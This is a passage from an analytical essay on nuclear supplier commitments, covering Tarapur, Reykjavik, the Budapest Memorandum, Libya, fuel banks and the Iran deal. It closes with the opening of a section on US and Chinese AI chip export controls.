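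They did not promise to stop such sales. West Germany had agreed in June 1975 to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. When the group, now with twelve members, met in June 1976, the United States proposed a lasting policy of restraint. France was receptive, but West German officials were uncomfortable because of their deal with Brazil (Wilson Center, 1976).

The safeguards also had a gap. The guidelines required inspection only of the exported item and material made with it, so a country could run an inspected foreign reactor beside an uninspected one of its own, as India did. In November 1976 Britain proposed requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, according to a British report in Nonproarchive's *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023). The American delegates could not agree to anything until President-elect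 Jimmy Carter took office, and other suppliers later resisted. The group adopted this condition only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret programme.

### The Act that changed existing contracts

In March 1978, without waiting for the other suppliers, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. It required any buyer that was not a recognised nuclear-weapon state to put all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, whether or not they used American equipment. Buyers also needed American consent to reprocess American fuel. A country that exploded a nuclear device after the Act became law would lose its American supplies.

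The new conditions applied to new agreements and to future shipments under old ones. Countries that had built power stations to run on American fuel would have to accept terms that were not in their original contracts, or find fuel elsewhere.

The opening sections of the same law, the U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (1978), also commit the United States to "confirm the reliability" of its supplies to countries with good non-proliferation policies. Buyers had reason to worry about supply, because the American government had stopped signing new enrichment contracts in 1974, when its plants were fully booked. The Act told the president to seek an international fuel authority and to propose an interim stockpile with enough fuel for up to 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity, which would run a hundred large reactors for a year. Countries without nuclear weapons could have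 benefited only if they built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants of their own and put any existing ones under international management.

No such authority came into being. The stockpile would have been insurance, but the restrictions took effect without it.

The Act also made any American promise harder to keep by giving several bodies a chance to stop a shipment. The State Department first had to advise that an export would not harm American security. The independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission then had to find that the buyer met the criteria. If the commission refused, the president could overrule it, but Congress had sixty days to block him. Even a president who wanted to supply a reactor therefore could not guarantee fuel for its lifetime. If each yearly shipment had an independent 95% chance of approval, the chance of thirty years without a refusal would be about 21%.

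### Tarapur

India's Tarapur power station, near Bombay, shows how this affected a customer. Under a thirty-year agreement signed in 1963, the United States would supply all the enriched uranium for the station's two reactors, and India would use no other enriched uranium there. India also accepted safeguards at the plant. The exclusive-supply clause lowered *L*, India's payoff if the leader broke its word, because India could not lawfully buy replacement fuel while the agreement was in force.

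Deliveries slowed after the 1974 test. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Lok Sabha, India's lower house of parliament, that the plant needed about 17 to 21 tonnes of enriched uranium a year and had already had to cut its output (*Reported Decision of United States to Put off Release of Enriched Uranium*, 1978). A shipment of 7.6 tonnes due in September 1977 had not arrived. Carter had told the Indian parliament in January 1978 that it would come, but three American environmental groups then asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for public hearings, and the commission postponed its decision.

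Desai spoke less than two weeks after the Act became law. When members asked why he did not buy fuel elsewhere, he answered that the Americans had delayed but not refused, so the agreement still bound India. He also said he could have had plenty of fuel by signing the NPT, but would not sign even to save Tarapur: "if the cost is to close it, I will close it without hesitation".

In 1980 the commission refused to license two more shipments because India did not meet the new conditions. Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted to block him, but the Senate let the shipments through by 48 votes to 46. Carter's administration promised Congress that later shipments would have to meet the stricter terms.

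The foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, set out India's legal case in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). He argued that the 1963 agreement had the force of a treaty, so a later American law could not change it. American negotiators had replied that they had to follow their own law, and had suggested ending the agreement by mutual consent. One of the two fuel shipments that Carter had approved had still not arrived.

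But India had some leverage. In the same debate, a member read out a newspaper report of testimony by Warren Christopher, Carter's deputy secretary of state. Christopher had warned Congress that if America stopped supplying fuel, India would probably consider itself free of its own obligations. It might then reprocess the spent American fuel at Tarapur and separate the plutonium. That risk gave Washington a reason to find a solution that kept the safeguards in place.

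France provided that solution in 1982 by agreeing to supply Tarapur with fuel under the framework of the 1963 agreement. The plant stayed open under safeguards, and India neither signed the NPT nor opened its other plants to inspection. American pressure had made electricity scarcer but had not achieved its main aim.

The American case was stronger than Indian politicians admitted. India had used a reactor and heavy water supplied for peaceful purposes to make the nuclear explosive it tested, so Washington had grounds to doubt its other promises. The Wisconsin Project argued in *Stopping the Indian Bomb* that the United States had been too lenient, and that it could still restrain India if it applied its controls vigorously and worked with other suppliers. But India had not diverted fuel from Tarapur. Congress used a law passed four years after the test to punish India there for what it had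 done at another reactor.

### EURATOM and Japan

EURATOM's older agreement gave the United States no veto over the reprocessing of American fuel. The Act gave EURATOM thirty days to agree to negotiate a new one. When it did not, Washington suspended export licences in April 1978, until EURATOM agreed to talks in July.

The talks then made no progress for years, with few consequences. The Act let the president extend the exemption a year at a time for a "group of nations" if ending cooperation would seriously harm non-proliferation or security. Presidents did so for EURATOM every year from 1980 to 1995, and a new agreement took effect in 1996.

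India received no such permanent flexibility. One legitimate reason was that inspectors already covered the civilian plants of EURATOM's members without nuclear weapons. But the Europeans were also building their own enrichment plants and could buy Soviet enrichment. A leader is more likely to keep its old promises to a customer with such alternatives.

The clash with Japan began before the Act. Within a year of ratifying the NPT in June 1976, Japan had finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai Mura, but it needed American agreement to process American fuel there. Carter had just put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and wanted other countries to do the same. This was reciprocal but unequal, because the United States had plenty of coal and uranium, while Japan imported nearly all its fuel.

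A compromise in September 1977 let Japan process up to 99 tonnes over two years. The United States extended the arrangement repeatedly until a new agreement in 1988 gave Japan long-term consent in advance. For a decade, Japan had to run an expensive plant on temporary American permission, even though it had joined the treaty as the United States had asked.

Squassoni (2008), in *Looking Back*, considers the Act's aims timeless and thinks its approach to enrichment and reprocessing may still be needed. She notes that it drew public attention again in 2008, when Washington approved nuclear trade with India on special terms. The Act's aims may well have been right, but Congress could have pursued them by applying the new terms only to new agreements. It would then have had much less influence over existing customers, which depended on American fuel. Other governments could see that this dependence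 gave Congress its influence and let it demand more later, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes.

### A cartel or a condition of trade?

Governments set up three more supplier groups after the NSG, each in response to a particular danger.

| Group | Started | What it controls | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals and equipment for chemical weapons; later also biological ones | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran |
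| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones, and the parts and technology for them | The spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related civilian technology | The end of CoCom |

The missile regime is strictest about systems that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, which members should almost never export. Wassenaar is much looser than CoCom was. It names no target country, and its members exchange information but decide for themselves whether to sell. Russia was a founding member, and Lind and Mastanduno report that it has since obstructed updates to the lists and used the shared information for intelligence.

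Importing countries had complained about this system since the suppliers' secret meetings in London. They argued that Article IV of the NPT had promised them the fullest possible exchange of nuclear technology, and that a few rich exporters had then rewritten the promise without consulting them. The State Department was reluctant to publish the guidelines, partly because they did not require safeguards on all of a buyer's plants. But it agreed to let the IAEA publish them to dispel fears of a "secret cartel", according to the Wilson Center's summary of State Department telegrams.

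The suppliers replied that controls make trade possible. Without shared terms, an exporter that insists on inspections loses business to one that doesn't, so governments would have to choose between selling carelessly and not selling at all. Buyers can also learn from a published list what they must accept before they negotiate. After the Indian test, legislatures might have banned nuclear exports altogether if they had no assurance about how buyers would use them.

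The suppliers competed fiercely for reactor contracts and did not fix prices or divide up customers, so they were not a cartel in the ordinary sense. France gave up a lucrative sale when it stopped helping Pakistan build a reprocessing plant, which is hard to explain as a plan to make money. But restraint in selling enrichment technology had one effect that a cartel would want, because a country that cannot buy an enrichment plant has to keep buying fuel, often from the countries that refused to sell it the plant.

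The critics had a stronger case about who made the rules. An importer could meet every condition and still be unable to stop the suppliers from adding another, as Tarapur's operators had found with a single supplier.

Several outsiders dealt with this by joining. Argentina, South Africa and Brazil entered the NSG between 1994 and 1996. They had given up nuclear weapons or weapons-related programmes, and membership helped to show it. They were also able to export nuclear goods, and as members they could vote on the rules and veto changes. Russia's entry into the missile regime in 1995 was closer to a bargain. The United States had imposed sanctions over a Russian sale of rocket technology to India. In 1993 Russia agreed to limit the sale and follow the regime's rules, while negotiating access to the American market for satellite launches and a place in the space station. India joined the missile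 regime, Wassenaar and the Australia Group between 2016 and 2018.

These decisions are better evidence that membership was useful than that outsiders had come to think the groups fair. Each new member also left the remaining outsiders with fewer suppliers, which reduced the benefit of staying out.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research a shield, possibly based partly in space, against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and use the shield to stop whatever retaliation the Soviet Union could still launch. They also relied on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited such defences on both sides.

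Reagan tried to answer this fear when he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 October 1986. That afternoon he proposed that both countries eliminate their ballistic missiles and that the United States share its defences. The American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) quotes the offer as "We will agree now to a Treaty committing to do so". If both countries had defences and neither had missiles, neither could use its defences to cover a first strike.

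Reagan cited the Baruch Plan in support of the offer. He recalled that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it had proposed to put them under international control, although it "could have dictated to the whole world". The example helped him less than he seems to have thought, because Soviet officials remembered a plan under which the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

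Gorbachev said he could not take the sharing offer seriously when the United States was unwilling to give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". He said it would take "a second American Revolution" for Washington to share its best technology, and he did not expect one. Reagan did not dispute the examples, but said he would give up the project himself if he thought its benefits would not go to others. Gorbachev replied that he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

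Gorbachev's comparison was effective. Carter and Reagan had restricted oil and gas equipment for political reasons even where CoCom permitted its sale, and a government that withholds ordinary machinery when relations are bad seems even less likely to hand over its most advanced military technology. But selling the Soviet Union a dairy plant would have proved little about whether the United States would share missile defence. By Kydd's standard, a reassuring gesture had to be one that a government planning to keep missile defence for itself would not risk, such as giving early access to the research.

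Reagan repeated the offer the next morning, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). He described a binding treaty to share research that showed promise for defence, and said the United States would share out of self-interest, because a technology available to everyone would threaten nobody. This was his best argument, since a promise is more believable when keeping it benefits the person making it. Gorbachev did not take up the argument and returned to the ABM Treaty, insisting that both sides stay in it for ten years and keep SDI research in the laboratory.

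In the last session at Reykjavik, Reagan offered a written text that would eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles by 1996, after which "each side may deploy defensive systems if they so desire". The text in the Russian *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986) had no clause on sharing those systems. Gorbachev insisted that tests of defensive systems be confined to the laboratory, which Reagan would not accept. Gorbachev said Moscow would call him a fool if he let the United States test in space while both sides were destroying their missiles.

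Reagan's refusal to limit SDI was more believable than his offer to share it. He explained that he had pledged to the American people to pursue the programme and that giving way would hurt him badly at home. But nobody at home would have punished him, or a later president, for failing to share it, and he would have been out of office for years by the time there was anything to share. Sharing would also have required the American government to release technology much more sensitive than the goods it was pressing its CoCom allies not to sell.

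Disbelief in the offer did not by itself cause the summit to fail. Gorbachev's scientists had told him that the Soviet Union could defeat a shield cheaply with decoys and extra warheads, and he told Reagan that the Soviet response would differ from SDI. He might not have wanted the technology even if he had trusted Reagan to deliver it. But a believable promise to share could have made American testing less threatening, and testing was the issue the two men could not agree on. During the overnight talks between their advisers, the Soviet negotiator Georgy Arbatov said that the American position required "an exceptional level of trust".

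Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, think Reagan's offer was apparently sincere. They suggest that if Gorbachev had simply accepted it, public support would have put pressure on Washington to deliver, against fierce opposition from the American military. Gorbachev would have lost little by accepting if he could have made Soviet missile cuts depend on transfers of technology. Under the terms offered, however, he would have had to destroy his missiles over ten years and wait for the shield. Within weeks of the summit, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that eliminating ballistic missiles would require large increases in spending on conventional forces.

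## Fuel guarantees, security promises and broken agreements, 1994 to 2026

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev refused to destroy his missiles first and wait for the United States to deliver what it had promised. Ukraine accepted roughly that kind of bargain in 1994. The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 had left the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on Ukrainian soil, though Moscow still held the launch codes. By 1996 Ukraine had sent all the warheads to Russia for dismantling.

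### What Ukraine received for its warheads

As part of the bargain, the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed in January 1994 that the United States would pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers, and that Russia would supply reactor fuel in return for the highly enriched uranium in the warheads. According to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024), the deal also brought forgiveness of oil and gas debts, and the fuel gave Ukraine electricity for the next decade. Warheads and fuel moved in batches, and both sides delivered, as one would expect from Fearon's argument about small transfers.

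A security promise could not be delivered in batches. Ukraine, the United States, Britain and Russia signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* in Budapest on 5 December 1994. In the first five of its six points, the three powers "reaffirm" commitments such as respecting Ukraine's borders and not using force against it. Only two points call for action. The three powers will seek help from the Security Council if Ukraine faces aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", and all four signatories will consult if a question arises about the commitments. India had rejected a similar promise in 1968 because it added nothing to the UN Charter.

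Ukraine had asked for more. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the agreement, explains in *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (CISAC, Stanford) that Washington offered "assurances" because "guarantees" implied a commitment to fight. American officials told the Ukrainians that the United States would act if Russia broke its word, but they ruled out sending troops and did not discuss what the United States would do instead.

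Russia seized Crimea in 2014, fought in the Donbas region and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. When American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris in March 2014, the Russian foreign minister was in the city but did not join them. The Ukrainian foreign ministry complained in 2024 that the promised consultations had never taken place, despite its repeated attempts to start them (Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Foreign Ministry sees NATO membership as only security guarantee for Ukraine*).

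Pifer argues that the United States and Britain kept their promises, and that well over $100 billion in American aid over three years was consistent with what officials had said in 1994. He is right about the text. The duty to go to the Security Council was even narrower than he suggests, because it covered only nuclear aggression, and Russia could have vetoed any action. But the promises were a poor substitute for a deterrent, because the United States and Britain could keep them while Ukraine lost a fifth of its territory.

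Ukraine had poor alternatives to signing. Most of the plants that maintained the warheads were in Russia, and Ukrainian officials who looked into keeping some of the warheads concluded that the country could not afford it. A nuclear Ukraine would also have lost Western loans and aid, and Pifer thinks Russia might have attacked it in 1994. In the acceptance rule, *A* was very low, so Ukraine's signature is weak evidence that it believed the assurances. It could perhaps have held out for a better promise, but Pifer says Washington and London were not prepared to give one.

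The broken promise changed what Ukraine would accept. On the thirtieth anniversary of the Budapest Memorandum, Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha told European governments that there would be no compromise on future security (*Statement by H.E. Mr. Andrii Sybiha*, 2024). A year later he asked for guarantees with concrete mechanisms and said Ukraine trusted "the strength of our army" rather than empty pledges (Socportal, *Ukraine will not repeat the mistake of the Budapest memorandum*, 2025).

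### Libya gives up its programme

Libya had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a nuclear weapons programme, much of it with the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it had no bomb to surrender. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is usually said to have frightened Muammar Gaddafi into giving up the programme. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the negotiations, argues that fear alone was not enough, because he also had to believe that confessing would not bring an attack anyway. He took American threats more seriously after the 11 September 2001 attacks, yet he bought an entire enrichment plant from Khan.

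The United States and Britain slowly found ways to reassure Gaddafi. They had already separated the sanctions over the Lockerbie airliner bombing from those over weapons, so Libya could settle one dispute at a time. They kept the talks secret from Israel and from American hardliners who might have wrecked them. In October 2003 they seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya, then showed Libyan officials the evidence in private. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam said this discretion convinced his father that the two countries were not looking for a pretext for war.

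By Kydd's standard it was a good signal, because a government planning an invasion would have wanted to publicise the find, and the seizure also put valuable informants in Khan's network at risk. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein in December, Gaddafi hesitated again, and Tony Blair had to reassure him by telephone. Libya announced its decision on 19 December.

The Libyans had asked for a non-aggression pact, and their counterparts replied that Libya must disarm first. The United States never gave a written security assurance, but Britain did in 2006, in a joint letter that promised to refrain from force against Libya's "territorial integrity or political independence". Libya regained diplomatic relations and a seat on the Security Council, but by late 2004 it was disappointed by slow sanctions relief and the lack of arms sales, according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's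 Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*.

In March 2011, as Gaddafi's forces closed in on rebels in Benghazi, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. The NATO air campaign that followed helped the rebels overthrow him, and they killed him in October. *They Will Laugh at Us* treats the intervention as a breach of the bargain by both Western governments. The governments could answer that the bargain was about weapons and that they had not promised to stand aside while Gaddafi attacked his own people. That defence is reasonable, but it would do little to reassure another dictator considering a similar bargain.

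### What other governments learned

Within days, North Korea's foreign ministry publicly called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", PRI (2011) reported. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that anyone in Pyongyang who still favoured a deal would now keep quiet. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing over his equipment in return for what amounted to "candy or chocolate".

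These statements are weak evidence that Libya changed anyone's policy. CFR's *The "Libya Model" and What's Next in North Korea* (2011) points out that North Korea had rejected the "Libya model" and tested a bomb in 2006, so Libya only helped it justify a decision it had already made. It is also not obvious that a nuclear programme would have saved Gaddafi. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* says the programme was failing when he gave it up, though Libyan leaders thought they were only a few years from a weapon.

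HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, groups Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran and finds an incentive structure that "rewards proliferators and imperils adherents". The four cases fit that description, but they leave out South Africa, Kazakhstan and Brazil, which gave up weapons or weapons-related programmes and were not invaded.

Khamenei's conduct also complicates the lesson. Four years after mocking Gaddafi, he allowed his government to accept tight limits on Iran's programme. Unlike Libya, Iran kept its enrichment plants, so it could restart if the other side broke the deal. If governments learned anything from Libya, it may have been to insist on keeping that ability.

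### Reserves of reactor fuel

Governments that wanted to stop enrichment from spreading had to answer a similar worry, that a country relying on one foreign supplier could lose the fuel for its power reactors. This had happened to India's Tarapur plant after the American law of 1978. Western suppliers had also abandoned their nuclear contracts with Iran after its 1979 revolution.

In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that exporters refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have full-scale, working plants. Countries that renounced these technologies would get reliable access to fuel. His Global Nuclear Energy Partnership of 2006 added the possibility that supplier countries would lease fuel and take it back after use. Two international fuel reserves followed.

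| Offer | Who controls release | Must users give up enrichment? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American partnership, 2006 | Supplier governments | Yes at first; dropped in the 2007 principles | Became a discussion forum in 2010 |
| Russian reserve at Angarsk, 2010 | The IAEA requests fuel; Russia owns and ships it | No | No public record of use |
| IAEA bank in Kazakhstan, 2019 | The IAEA's Director General | No | No public record of use |

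Many non-aligned governments saw Bush's proposal as adding a second division to the NPT's split between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Countries with enrichment plants would keep them and sell fuel to everyone else. The plan also gave other governments a reason to start enriching uranium quickly. Argentina announced in 2006 that it would revive its old enrichment plant, probably in part because it feared becoming a permanent customer.

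The later offers therefore did not restrict the right to enrich, but some states remained suspicious. When the IAEA's Board voted on the Russian reserve in November 2009, 23 members supported it and eight opposed it, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa. A year later the Board approved the agency's own fuel bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. International ownership probably helped, although some of the earlier opponents had left the Board by then. Critics still worried that accepting guaranteed fuel would lead to an obligation to do without enrichment.

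The bank in Kazakhstan holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. Donors, including the United States, the European Union and the investor Warren Buffett, contributed about $150 million. To buy from the bank, a country must have lost its supply and be unable to replace it commercially or from another government. It must also have IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, with no unresolved case before the Board. The Director General can then release the fuel without consulting the donors or holding a Board vote, so the United States bound itself by helping to pay for uranium that it can't withhold.

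But India would not have qualified during the Tarapur dispute, because it refused full safeguards, and Iran would not qualify today. The bank insures countries that follow the rules, which are the ones suppliers are least likely to cut off. It also holds uranium rather than finished fuel assemblies, so a country would still depend on the few companies that can make assemblies for its reactor. The lack of withdrawals does not prove that the bank is useless, but there is also no clear example of a government giving up an enrichment plant because of it, which is a better test.

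### The Emirates renounce enrichment and India gets an exemption

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) did renounce enrichment, ten years before the bank opened. Its 2009 agreement with the United States legally bars it from enriching or reprocessing on its territory, and American officials began calling these terms the "gold standard". In return, the UAE received access to American technology and the right to ask for renegotiation if Washington gives another non-nuclear country in the Middle East better terms.

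The UAE gave up little, since it had no enrichment programme and relied on American protection. It also protected its fuel supply better than any fuel bank would, by signing contracts with six suppliers from several countries. It bought four reactors from South Korea, and the last began commercial operation in 2024. Saudi Arabia and Jordan refused to make the same commitment in their own talks with Washington. Both had uranium ambitions and did not want to give up the option permanently.

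India obtained nuclear trade without joining the NPT. Under an agreement with Bush, it would put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and could keep the other eight for military use. It also promised to continue its moratorium on testing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had required full safeguards of its customers since 1992, so it had to make an exception for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted, but the United States pressed them heavily and none would veto the exemption alone. The group granted it on 6 September 2008.

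In the agreement, the United States also promised to support a fuel reserve that would last the lifetime of India's inspected reactors, and to bring in other suppliers if deliveries stopped. Bush told Congress that these commitments were political and not legally binding. Even so, India, which was outside the treaty, had been promised more than the fuel bank would offer to members.

Supporters argued, fairly, that the deal brought more reactors under inspection and recognised a bomb that India was never going to give up. But the exemption also showed states that had accepted the treaty's limits that a large enough country could refuse them, wait, and still trade. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it, and China went on selling it reactors anyway. No member left the treaty over India, but membership became less valuable. It became harder to tell a government like Brazil's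 that it had to accept still stricter inspections to take part in nuclear trade.

### Iran's bargain of 2015

Iran reached its agreement on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. It cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds and shipped most of its stock to Russia. American officials estimated that with these steps Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

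The inspections went well beyond ordinary safeguards. The IAEA could monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mines and mills for 25, which made it much harder to supply a secret plant. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission of the eight parties, including the European Union, could order it to comply within 24 days of the request. The order needed five votes, so the five Western parties could issue it on their own.

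The agreement also kept permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator, a problem that had defeated Baruch. If a party complained that Iran was cheating, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

The agreement called for reciprocal steps, but Iran acted first. It removed centrifuges, exported uranium and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, and the IAEA confirmed all this before sanctions relief began in January 2016. The American steps were easier to undo. Congress left its sanctions in law, and the president waived them for months at a time. The agreement was also not a treaty, because the Senate would not have approved one. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had publicly warned Iran that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

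President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. The first objection had some merit, since Iran would have been free to expand enrichment in the 2030s and would have had a richer economy by then. But leaving the deal led Iran to expand enrichment sooner. Iran waited a year for European governments to make up the lost trade, and when they couldn't, it began breaking the limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

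This is the clearest case of a broken promise making the next agreement harder to reach. When President Joe Biden tried to revive the agreement in 2021 and 2022, Iranian negotiators demanded a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again. The Americans replied that no president could give one. Other disputes also blocked the talks, including the IAEA's questions about old uranium traces, but the demand for a guarantee had no technical solution. The terms offered to Iran also affected other countries. In 2015 Ed Royce, who chaired the House foreign affairs committee, said the UAE's ambassador had told him that his country no longer felt bound to forgo enrichment after Iran had won the right to it. The UAE has nevertheless kept its promise not to enrich.

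### The strikes and the missing uranium

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next planned round of American-Iranian talks, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Britain, France and Germany then used the 2015 mechanism to bring back UN sanctions that September. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second war, and their first strikes killed Khamenei.

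Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. That is enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's rough measure of 25 kg of uranium-235 for a first bomb. Inspectors should check such material every month. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), inspectors have not seen it since June 2025, and the agency does not know the exact location of a new enrichment site at Isfahan that they were due to visit on the day the bombing started.

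Iran now says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities again. It also says it has a "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards duties once conditions permit. Its ambassador told the Board on 19 November that blaming Iran confused cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). At the November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi reported that his inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*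 (2026)).

Iran's argument is an extreme form of the transparency-security trade-off, because inspectors who locate the uranium also identify a target. Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to protect confidential data. The fear is plausible, but a government that wanted to hide material for a bomb would say the same, and only access could show which explanation is right. The IAEA has suggested gradual technical steps, which would at least let Iran reveal a little at a time.

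### The treaty after the 2026 conference

The dispute over Iran also prevented the NPT Review Conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026, from adopting a final document. The United States insisted that the document declare that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the text forward because he saw that he had no consensus. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked a separate decision on improving the review process.

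Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear powers criticized one another's arsenals in public but worked together to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), one of the lost passages said that the treaty's indefinite extension did not entitle these powers to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Non-nuclear states had little leverage to defend that passage because they had given up their renewal vote in 1995.

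The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in a row, though the treaty's 191 parties remain legally bound by it. North Korea is still the only state to have announced its withdrawal. But Iran could withdraw on three months' notice, and it would then have a stock of near-weapons-grade uranium that nobody outside the country can locate.

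## What the United States and China have offered other countries on AI, 2022 to 2026

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models depend on compute, meaning the chips and processing power used to train and run them. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips. One Taiwanese company makes most of them, using machines that only one Dutch company can build. This puts Washington and a few allies in much the same position as the nuclear supplier groups. China is behind in chips, but its companies publish many of the best models that anyone can download and run.

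Few US or Chinese AI policies are stewardship offers in the sense used here, though both governments describe their policies as good for the rest of the world.

| Measure | Kind | What binds its author |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls, 2022 | Denial | Nothing |
| American diffusion rule, January 2025 | Stewardship offer: supply on conditions | Nothing; withdrawn after four months |
| American AI exports programme, July 2025 | Sale | Company contracts, subject to export licences |
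| China's governance initiative, 2023 | Consultation | Nothing |
| China's proposed world AI organisation, 2025 | Stewardship offer, mostly without terms | Nothing in the proposal |
| Chinese open-weight models | Sharing by companies, without policing | Nobody can recall a released model |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | Denial | Nothing |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | Consultation | A political promise |

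### Keeping the best chips from China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule covered a chip if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second and if its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was handling, came to at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 does 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, so the rule covered it by a small margin. Nvidia responded by slowing the connection to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the modified chip in China as the A800.

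Washington dropped the connection test a year later. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, because chips could reach China through them.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the aim in September 2022, saying that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The controls named no condition that China could meet to get the chips, so they simply denied China the chips. China complained to the World Trade Organization and in 2024 set up a state fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its own chip industry.

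The United States imposed controls first and brought in its allies afterwards. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make chipmaking machines, introduced their own controls in 2023. Neither had the veto that CoCom members had held over the Cold War embargo.

President Trump's second administration both withheld chips from China and allowed sales. In July 2025 it decided to let Nvidia resume selling China a weaker chip, the H20. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of a better chip, the H200, on condition that the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

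The H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described a "paucity of orders" as China built its own chips, and thought China was probably many years behind. China may be accepting worse chips now to avoid depending on a supplier that has said it is selling chips to make China dependent.

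### The diffusion rule and its three tiers

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and about twenty other countries could buy essentially none. The remaining countries, well over a hundred, were in a middle tier with quotas. This tier included India, Israel, Switzerland, the Gulf states and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

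The quotas used the same measure of performance as the 2022 controls. A middle-tier country could import chips with a combined score of 790 million through the end of 2027. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the quota allowed roughly 50,000 H100s, half of the 100,000 that Elon Musk's company xAI already had in one cluster in Memphis.

A country could get more in several ways:

- Its government could sign an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security, which doubled the quota.
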